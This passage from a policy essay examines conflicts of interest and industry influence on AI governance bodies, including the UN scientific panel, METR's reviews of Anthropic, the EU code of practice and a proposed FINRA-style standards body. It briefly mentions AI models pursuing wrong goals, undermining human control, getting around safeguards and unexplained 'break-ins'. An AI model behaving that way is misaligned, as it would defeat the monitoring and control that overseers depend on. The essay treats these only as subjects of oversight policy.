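The panel had more trouble with methyl bromide, a gas that strawberry and tomato growers used to sterilise soil. Many growers saw no replacement that was as good and as cheap. Industrialised countries were supposed to have stopped using methyl bromide by 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, and the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to about 37% of its 1991 use. The sociologist Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), treats this episode as a failure of the treaty. In 2012 governments adopted stricter disclosure and recusal rules for the panel,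 which require members with a conflict of interest to stay out of certain decisions.

The ozone case suggests a similar job for engineers at AI labs. If governments had already decided that every developer must monitor its agents, the engineers could say which monitors work, what they cost and how soon others could install them. Some firms would gain by selling monitoring tools. The engineers would be less reliable on whether a model is too dangerous to release, because no lab gains from a finding that its own model is too dangerous. Their answer would also be harder to check. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

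### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field, and their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

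The UN chose the members through an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

The United States objected to the "nontransparent" process for selecting the experts, according to the Inquirer. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated.

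Five members work for large companies that build or sell AI (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank), according to the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. Several others founded or run smaller firms, and one founded Alibaba's cloud business. Most members are academics, and none lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from dominating the panel, but twenty companies with two employees each could in theory fill every seat.

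Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish them, and it has no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The European Commission does publish the declarations of its own AI panel's members.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. The panel warned that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them, and that the institutions needed for independent assessment are still "embryonic". The report reflects a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, supported the work. The panel's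 first full annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions and for not publishing its members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' interests and to have such a committee, with rules on recusal.

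They also point out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers. A panel could exclude every company employee and still depend on company evidence, just as the food panels depend on manufacturers' studies. If the data are inadequate, though, the food panels can refuse to set an acceptable intake, which makes the product harder to sell. The UN panel can only work with existing research, so a lab faces no similar consequence for not publishing.

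Tucker and colleagues suggest that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. If so, publishing shareholdings would not reveal the bias, since a scientist can favour a subject without earning anything from it. Tucker and colleagues propose publishing how the panel chooses its priorities and recording minority views. One of the group, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

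Companies only comment on a draft of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government originally commissioned, whereas company employees on the UN panel help to write its assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so the two projects are not fully independent checks on each other.

Companies are less likely to skew a report by commenting on drafts than by holding seats, but readers need a way to see what the comments changed. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts together with the authors' replies. If AI reports did the same, readers could tell whether a lab had corrected a factual mistake or asked for a softer conclusion, and how the writers had responded.

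### Safety researchers and their dependence on labs

Bodies may want experts on how advanced AI could cause serious harm, but many of these experts depend on frontier labs. Some work for a lab or own shares in one, and others receive a lab's funding or free use of its models. Researchers with none of these ties may still need a lab's permission to access the systems they study.

METR's dealings with Anthropic show both what access can achieve and how a lab can limit it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) presents METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal report, which included material the company had withheld from the public version.

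Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because its safeguards or training were good enough. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But when a lab has a veto, the public sees only the reviews the lab allows, so one published review cannot show how the lab would treat a more damaging one.

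Anthropic changed its terms that month, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for a first study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but received free use of the company's models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

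In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

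METR disagreed with the company despite these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had also found that February's section on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion.

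SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks such criticism is not enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Similar ties might require an accountant to refuse an audit.

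Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic chose to let METR in and could choose otherwise. The comparison with accountants is a less convincing reason to exclude METR. Companies can choose among many accountants, but few people outside the labs can evaluate frontier models, and many of those have worked with lab staff. A rule against all social ties might leave an AI body with independent experts who cannot evaluate the models.

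### Leaving the labs or staying

Some researchers could reduce their dependence on AI companies by changing jobs. On 8 October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The main benefit for an international body is that researchers who leave can hold expert seats without drawing a salary from a company they may have to criticise. Their departure also makes it harder for a lab to present its safety team as proof that outside rules are unnecessary. Bengio has an interest in the matter because he co-leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI and might hire some of those who leave.

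Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known case for working on safety inside a leading lab. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the industry. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argues that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He cites Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and its strong safeguards against the misuse of biology, which he says were commercially costly. The argument also justifies Anthropic's business of building the most powerful models.

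Anthropic's break-ins give some support to both sides. The company first blamed a faulty setup, and staff with access to the transcripts could correct that explanation, which is a reason to stay at the company. But Anthropic had also given the explanation to Congress, and it withdrew that statement only later.

People who leave labs also fall behind quickly. METR estimated that Anthropic's models made as much progress in the past year as they would have made in roughly two years at the earlier pace. A researcher who left a year ago may still judge methods very well but could be badly out of date on what the newest models can do. If everyone who worried about safety left, the staff labs sent to international meetings would also be less likely to raise problems.

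Leaving does not always free researchers to speak, either. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish staff for raising concerns about risk. Bengio endorsed it. An international body would do best to take evidence from current staff about their own systems, but give most of the seats that decide on findings to people no lab employs.

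### Matching rules to dependence

Conflict-of-interest rules work only if they address how a researcher depends on a lab. Four rules cover most cases, though some kinds of dependence need more than one.

| How the researcher depends on a lab | What may go wrong | Rules that help | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary or shares | Softens findings about the employer or attacks its rivals | Disclosure and recusal | Habits of thought from the workplace |
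| Grants or free use of models | Avoids conclusions that might end the support | Disclosure of amounts, recusal, payment from a common fund | A shortage of other money |
| Permission to see systems | Holds back to keep access, or loses it after criticism | Guaranteed access | The lab still chooses which records it keeps |
| Confidentiality terms | The lab vetoes a report or removes its evidence | A right to publish | Some secrets must stay secret |
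| Friends and shared offices | Comes to see problems as the lab does | Disclosure, members from other backgrounds | Nobody can measure the effect |

Disclosure is easy, but it does little to help a researcher who fears losing access. METR openly stated that Anthropic could veto its October review. Readers could take that into account, but Anthropic could still have used the veto if METR had reached a harsher conclusion.

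Recusal weakens a small panel more than a large one. If the UN panel's five employees of large companies withdrew from a finding about frontier models, 35 members would remain. If the six aspartame experts with reported ties to ILSI had withdrawn, the additives panel would have had seven members left. A small panel should therefore screen members before appointing them, while a large one can admit company scientists and exclude them from certain decisions. The recusal rule must also define a conflict of interest. A Google DeepMind employee has an obvious interest in a finding about Gemini, but also has an interest in one about a competitor's model.

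Guaranteed access means that a lab cannot end an evaluation because it dislikes the findings. A contract could give an evaluator access for two years and let the lab end it early only for a serious breach of security. A law would be stronger, because a lab can decline to renew a contract. An international body could not impose such a law, so governments would have to make access a condition of selling models in their countries.

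A right to publish needs some limits, since full details of how a model helped design a weapon could be dangerous. METR's terms in November were a partial solution, but Anthropic still decided what to remove. An official from the international body, bound to secrecy, could read the uncut version and settle disputes. The official would allow cuts that protect security or genuine trade secrets, but not those that only spare the lab embarrassment.

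Even with all these rules, readers would have to trust the judgement of people who had seen the evidence. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards through opaque judgement, because others need to see the evidence and challenge the reasoning. An evaluator's confidential finding may be enough for a decision about one lab, but a standard for all labs needs a published method that a second team can repeat on another company's model.

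## Who speaks for the public: the place of civil society

Safety researchers can estimate how often an AI model will cause harm, but their expertise gives them no authority to decide how much harm the public should accept. Governments have a better claim to that authority, though many depend on companies for advice or want their own AI industry to grow. An international body therefore has reason to look for an organised party whose interests oppose the companies' and which can contest what they say.

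To counterbalance companies, civil society groups need the right to see drafts and comment on them, and money to pay people who may have to follow the work for years. They also need enough expertise to notice what a company has left out, because opposing experts reliably check each other only if both know the facts. Finally, they need a claim to represent someone, or companies can dismiss their delegates as speaking only for themselves.

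### How the ILO settles who represents workers

The ILO's constitution requires each government to choose its employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's "most representative" organisations, where these exist. A union that believes its government passed it over can complain to a credentials committee of one government, one employers' and one workers' delegate. The conference can then vote by a two-thirds majority to refuse the disputed delegate.

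The largest organisation does not always get the seat. In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, approved a Dutch workers' delegate whom the biggest union confederation opposed. Three smaller confederations, which together had more members, had agreed to the choice.

Unions bring experience as well as members. Louis (2019) found in *Who Decides?* that most workers' and employers' members of the ILO's Governing Body serve at least two three-year terms, and some stay for decades. They learn the procedures and get to know the staff, which gives them an advantage over government delegates, who change more often. Roy Trotman, a trade unionist from Barbados, chaired the workers' group from 2002 to 2011, although his country is one of the smallest in the ILO.

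The arrangement suits people who belong to a union. The ILO estimated in 2018 that about two billion people, 61% of the world's workers, had informal jobs, without the legal or social protection of regular employment. Few of these workers belong to one. Other organisations might speak for them, but unions and employers have usually worked together to keep non-governmental organisations (NGOs) out of the decision-making, arguing that NGOs are not representative. Governments disagree about whether to include them.

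Unions and employers are protecting their own position, but Louis reports that they also fear a larger role for NGOs would weaken collective bargaining and give official recognition to forms of work that harm workers. For example, an NGO that helps street vendors trade more safely may be less interested than a union in turning their work into regular jobs.

The ILO's partial remedy is to let outsiders join existing delegations. When the conference adopted a convention on domestic workers in 2011, about a dozen delegations, including those of Belgium, Brazil and the United Kingdom, brought people from associations specialising in domestic work. Many regular delegates valued the NGOs for raising awareness of subjects that unions and employers had neglected. But the members strictly limited how long NGOs could speak and sometimes reprimanded them for applauding or booing amendments. Louis concludes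 that NGOs did not radically change the balance of power in the negotiations.

### Open doors and travel costs at Codex

At the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a consumer group that wants to observe doesn't have to prove that it speaks for most consumers, but it must cover its own costs, which helps explain why so few of these groups attend.

Public money has gone to governments instead. In 2003 FAO and WHO launched the Codex Trust Fund, which paid for officials from developing countries and former communist economies to attend meetings. Since 2016 it has mainly supported multi-year projects that help selected countries build up their own food-standards committees. FAO and WHO planned to end this second phase in 2027, after which the poorest governments will have to find other money for the work.

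The fund could help a health ministry question a company's claims, but it did not pay for consumer groups to question the ministry. At the ILO, by contrast, each government must pay the travel costs of its workers' delegate as well as those of its own officials.

### The people AI affects

Neither arrangement transfers easily to AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but few belong to a users' organisation. Unions represent some of the workers whose jobs AI is changing, but often not freelance translators or illustrators. People not yet born may bear the worst consequences of a serious mistake, and they cannot appoint or dismiss a delegate.

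These groups also want different things. A cheap model that writes good advertising copy benefits the shopkeeper who uses it and harms the copywriter it replaces. A delay for more safety testing may protect future people but harm a patient who would benefit from the model now. An AI body therefore cannot expect the public's delegates to vote together, as workers' delegates at the ILO usually do.

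### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union brought companies and their critics into one process when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lawmakers had added these models to the EU's AI Act late in the negotiations and left the rules for them rather vague. The code supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this in another way.

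In July 2024 the European Commission invited companies, civil society, copyright holders and academics to take part in drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2024). Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, and the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) states that the Commission chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. They received 427 submissions before they began writing and 354 on the first draft.

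Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The Commission announced this at the start, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to these companies, and promised to make the minutes available to all participants.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that about 350 organisations could attend the general meetings but not the company workshops. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool where others could upvote them, and the organisers normally considered only the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves, and they sometimes had to request a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion. Several people told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes.

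Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. According to a participant from the free-speech organisation Article 19, the organisers said then that only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) confirms that the chairs were still planning such workshops in March 2025. By then the companies were about to attend their fourth round.

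A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's invitation, which offered developers workshops in addition to the general meetings.

The workshops are easier to defend than the decision to withhold the minutes. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, and the chairs expected the safety rules to bind only 5 to 15 companies, whose engineers could say which tests were feasible. But without the minutes, critics could not answer arguments they had not heard, which removed much of the benefit of including both sides.

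### What changed between the drafts

Several provisions became weaker as the drafting went on, although the final code kept some demanding ones.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | An example to consider when listing possible risks |
| Copyright | Developers must check datasets obtained from others | Measures mostly limited to data collected by web crawlers |
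| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment to protect them | Separate commitment removed |
| Outside evaluation | Required for the most advanced models | Still required, with exceptions |

The dispute over discrimination is the easiest to trace. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and automated AI research. The second draft created a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" but kept discrimination in the mandatory one. Google and Microsoft then sent governments papers asking, in identical wording, for discrimination to become optional, and the third draft made it optional.

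*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, responded to arguments for the change. One was that the new list matched safety policies many companies already had. The signatories replied that all but one of those policies made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child abuse material. Another was that discrimination arises mainly in the products built on a model, such as a recruitment tool, rather than in the model itself. The signatories replied that the Act requires model developers to assess such risks whatever duties it places on others.

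The third reason was legal. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models can discriminate too. This is a serious argument, but the same definition explicitly mentions harm to fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act rejected the narrow reading.

Civil society regained some ground when the final code dropped the two tiers, a change that Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcome in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. But the safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) still treats the risks differently. Developers must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must consider discrimination, privacy and child abuse material when they list other possible risks, but they have more freedom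 to conclude that these are not systemic. Groups worried about catastrophic risks therefore got more of what they wanted than groups worried about rights.

This comes closer to proof of capture than most of the Codex cases, because there is a stated public interest, an earlier draft to compare, and a matching request from companies before the change. It still does not meet the four-step test, because the chairs had a legal reason that they may have found convincing even without the companies' request, and the final text partly reversed the change.

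### The threat not to sign

Companies had leverage that civil society lacked. A voluntary code with no signatories would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was finished, that it would not sign. One civil society participant told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters had to offer enough to get their signatures. Civil society groups could only walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did. Others stayed because they feared the code would become weaker without them.

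Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, point out that the Commission could have given the code general validity across the EU without the companies' agreement. They also write that a few American companies got bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which signed the civil society letter. After the code was published, members of Parliament also complained that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant late changes, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

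Industry was dissatisfied too. A trade association for technology companies called the final code overly prescriptive. Torchio and Goodger, who had help from two civil society groups, still think the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully, although the process became less transparent around the third draft. They call the result an acceptable compromise.

The Commission had hired two consultancies and a think tank to organise the process, and insiders said that their work included summarising written comments for the drafters. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, about the consultancies' commercial ties. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties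 do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Even so, participants cannot tell whether a summary has left out the strongest part of a comment unless the organisers publish both the comments and the summaries.

By 2026 *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not listed. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code, so they kept a regular channel to the regulator after drafting ended.

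The Commission changed its method for the next code, on labelling AI-generated content. Its first workshops, in November 2025, put companies and civil society in the same sessions, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). Each side could then hear what the other asked for.

### The committee that writes Europe's AI standards

For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, technical standards will supply much of the detail. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write these standards, and they set up a joint committee on AI. Once the EU has recognised a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

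National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, choose the committee's experts, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 143 members, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and only a small share came from civil society. That 55% exceeds industry's share of the Codex nutrition committee, though some of the consultants may not have been working for industry.

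EU law provides some counterweight by funding European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standard-setting. ANEC, the consumer body, gets most of its budget this way. These organisations can attend and comment, but the national bodies vote on the finished standard. In October 2025, with the AI standards running late, CEN and CENELEC allowed small drafting groups to finish the most delayed texts and dropped the separate final vote for drafts that had passed an earlier vote. These changes save time but give small consumer organisations fewer chances to catch problems.

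Experts disagree about how far to trust such a process. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the AI Act relies on industry self-regulation more heavily than earlier EU product laws did. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a small panel of specialists mostly rejected continued EU reliance on self-regulation. But the panel also rated standard-setting with industry as fairly important for keeping the rules up to date. These answers are compatible if the panel wanted industry to help with the process without controlling it.

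### Civil society at the UN Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. In its statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union called the active involvement of all these groups an "essential precondition" for a relevant outcome.

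Some non-governmental organisations helped run the event. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, written a few days before the event, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes herself as co-lead of the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Co-leading a session gives a group some say over the questions governments discuss, though not over any text they later agree. Public accounts of the meeting give little evidence of whether civil society changed a government's position.

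Finlay's role also shows how hard it is to say who counts as civil society. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members now include companies, universities and campaign groups. The partnership can bring opposing sides together, but a body that needed a group to oppose the companies would have to choose a different one.

### Filling the public's seat

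The simplest option is to reserve seats for civil society. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, recommend copying the mixed membership of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose board has a permanent civil society seat. They add that vaccine recipients have no direct voice there. Gavi's 28-member board has only one civil society seat, compared with two for vaccine manufacturers. One delegate cannot follow every subject, and other members can easily outvote them.

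A seat on an AI safety body is of little use to a civil society group without the staff to do the work. These groups often had only one or two people to follow the entire EU code. If an AI body had four working groups, like those that drafted the code, it could pay for a consumer group, a union and a human rights organisation to each have one full-time specialist in each working group. Those twelve specialists, at $150,000 each, would cost $1.8 million a year, less than 0.2% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The groups might go easy on whoever pays them, but a fixed grant lasting several years, from a fund that neither the labs nor the body's own managers control, would reduce that risk.

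Citizens' panels avoid the question of which organisation speaks for the public, because organisers choose the members by lot. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people chosen this way from around the world. If the draw is truly random, a panel of that size has about a 0.6% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population, and a 37% chance for a group that makes up 1%. Companies cannot know in advance whom to lobby, though they may influence the experts who brief the panel.

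Such a panel could consider how much delay people would accept for more safety testing. Polls already provide a rough answer. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But people who answer a poll or sit on a panel for a few weekends can't check a technical draft line by line, or notice two years later that a company has weakened it.

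Unions and consumer bodies can do that kind of work, and they have members, budgets and experienced negotiators. They represent workers and buyers reasonably well, but are less suited to representing people harmed by someone else's use of AI, such as victims of a cyberattack. Unions might also support a dangerous project because it creates jobs. For future people, a public official may be the best available substitute. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews how they take long-term effects into account, though such an official still depends on the government that appoints them.

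Companies can fairly object that campaign groups may be unrepresentative or may themselves be captured. A group may need a dramatic accusation to attract donations, or may adopt the priorities of its largest donor. *Coded for Privileged Access* relies partly on anonymous participants who had lost arguments, although the lobbying papers it quotes are stronger evidence. The label "civil society" is also easy to misuse. CEPS, the think tank hired to support the EU code, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying corporate members.

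An AI body could follow the ILO in letting others challenge whether delegates are representative. Consumer, labour and human rights organisations would each choose their own delegates and publish their funding, and a credentials committee would hear complaints against them. A group that received, say, more than a tenth of its income from AI companies would sit with industry. Companies should be able to lodge complaints but not decide them, because otherwise they could choose their own opponents.

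## The roles frontier AI companies hold and seek

Frontier labs have mostly entered international AI meetings by invitation, with no written rules that other groups could use to challenge their presence. In 2026, three of the labs also began planning their own standards body. If it opens, they will own a body that writes rules instead of only attending meetings that others run.

### What companies may do today

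On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders had lunch in Évian, France, with the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of the French lab Mistral. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), the companies asked governments to share some oversight with them through common standards. Altman also warned the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

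The G7 has no charter and no permanent staff, so the host country draws up the guest list. The executives could speak directly to presidents and prime ministers, but they had no right to see drafts, propose text or come back the next year. The lunch was closer to lobbying than to a formal role, though the public at least knew who attended.

Companies could put their views to governments at the UN Global Dialogue in July, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules.

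Executives have a stronger position on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, launched that same month. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chairs it. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. The US and Chinese governments are absent, as are civil society and academics, who protested in an open letter. One signatory, the child safety expert Sonia Livingstone, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI.

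The commission works on widening access to AI and building trust in it. It cannot make rules, so a seat on it matters less than the list of members suggests. But its members can influence which problems the UN takes up in its work on AI, the kind of agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned most often.

The ITU's standards groups probably matter more, though they are less glamorous. A company can join as a fee-paying member, submit draft text and argue for it, but only governments vote. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products run on. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn the standard into a testing system. Huawei and China Mobile are among the backers of a new group on verifying the identity of AI agents. Arnaud Taddei of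 the US chip firm Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

Governments run the AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and develop the methods for testing them. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Companies have no seat in the network, but the institutes need unreleased models to test. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) that companies grant this access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time.

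| Body | How companies get in | What they may do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 lunch | Host's invitation | Speak to heads of government | Propose text or vote |
| UN Global Dialogue | Alongside researchers and civil society | Put their views to governments | Make rules |
| ITU's AI commission | Executives join as members | Co-chair and help set the agenda | Make rules |
| ITU standards groups | Paid membership | Submit and discuss draft text | Vote |
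| Safety institute network | No seat, only agreements with single institutes | Supply or withhold models | Take part in the network's decisions |

Five employees of large companies also sit on the UN's scientific panel in a personal capacity. None of these roles gives a lab a vote on a rule. The labs' most effective power is their ability to withhold a model, which no international body granted them.

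*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the institutes were well placed to help write international standards because they combine technical staff with a government mandate. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since lost much of its standing. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that its director left in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. An evaluator with weak government backing has more trouble persuading companies to hand over their models. By July 2026, the labs were proposing a different kind of evaluator.

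### How a self-regulatory organisation works

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its own members. The labs' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. FINRA's members fund it through fees.

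FINRA's power comes from a 1938 law that allowed brokers to form associations that police their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong, so a broker that FINRA expels usually has to close. The threat of expulsion gives FINRA's smaller penalties some force.

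To make a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it, collects comments and decides whether it is consistent with the law. The SEC can also amend FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA fines or suspends can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

### FINRA's record

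Despite these safeguards, FINRA has faced persistent complaints that it goes easy on brokers. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the firms that fund it, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly.

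FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although at least 13 appeared to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding such failures, but it used public records that others can check.

In a 2019 study of disciplinary records in FINRA's public database, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found new work in the industry within a year. In 2021 Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to erase complaints from the database were about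 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened its rules on erasing complaints two years later.

This is good evidence that enforcement was weak, but it does not meet the test for capture, because the studies do not show that brokers' influence caused the weakness or that a government agency with the same budget would have done better. Researchers could do this work only because FINRA publishes brokers' records, and AI labs have no equivalent duty to publish their incidents in one place.

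### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold, and any organisation whose model crossed the threshold would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below it, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

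At first the labs would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. It would first design the tests with the labs, then later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the method was shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market, including foreign models and those published for download. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger were serious enough.

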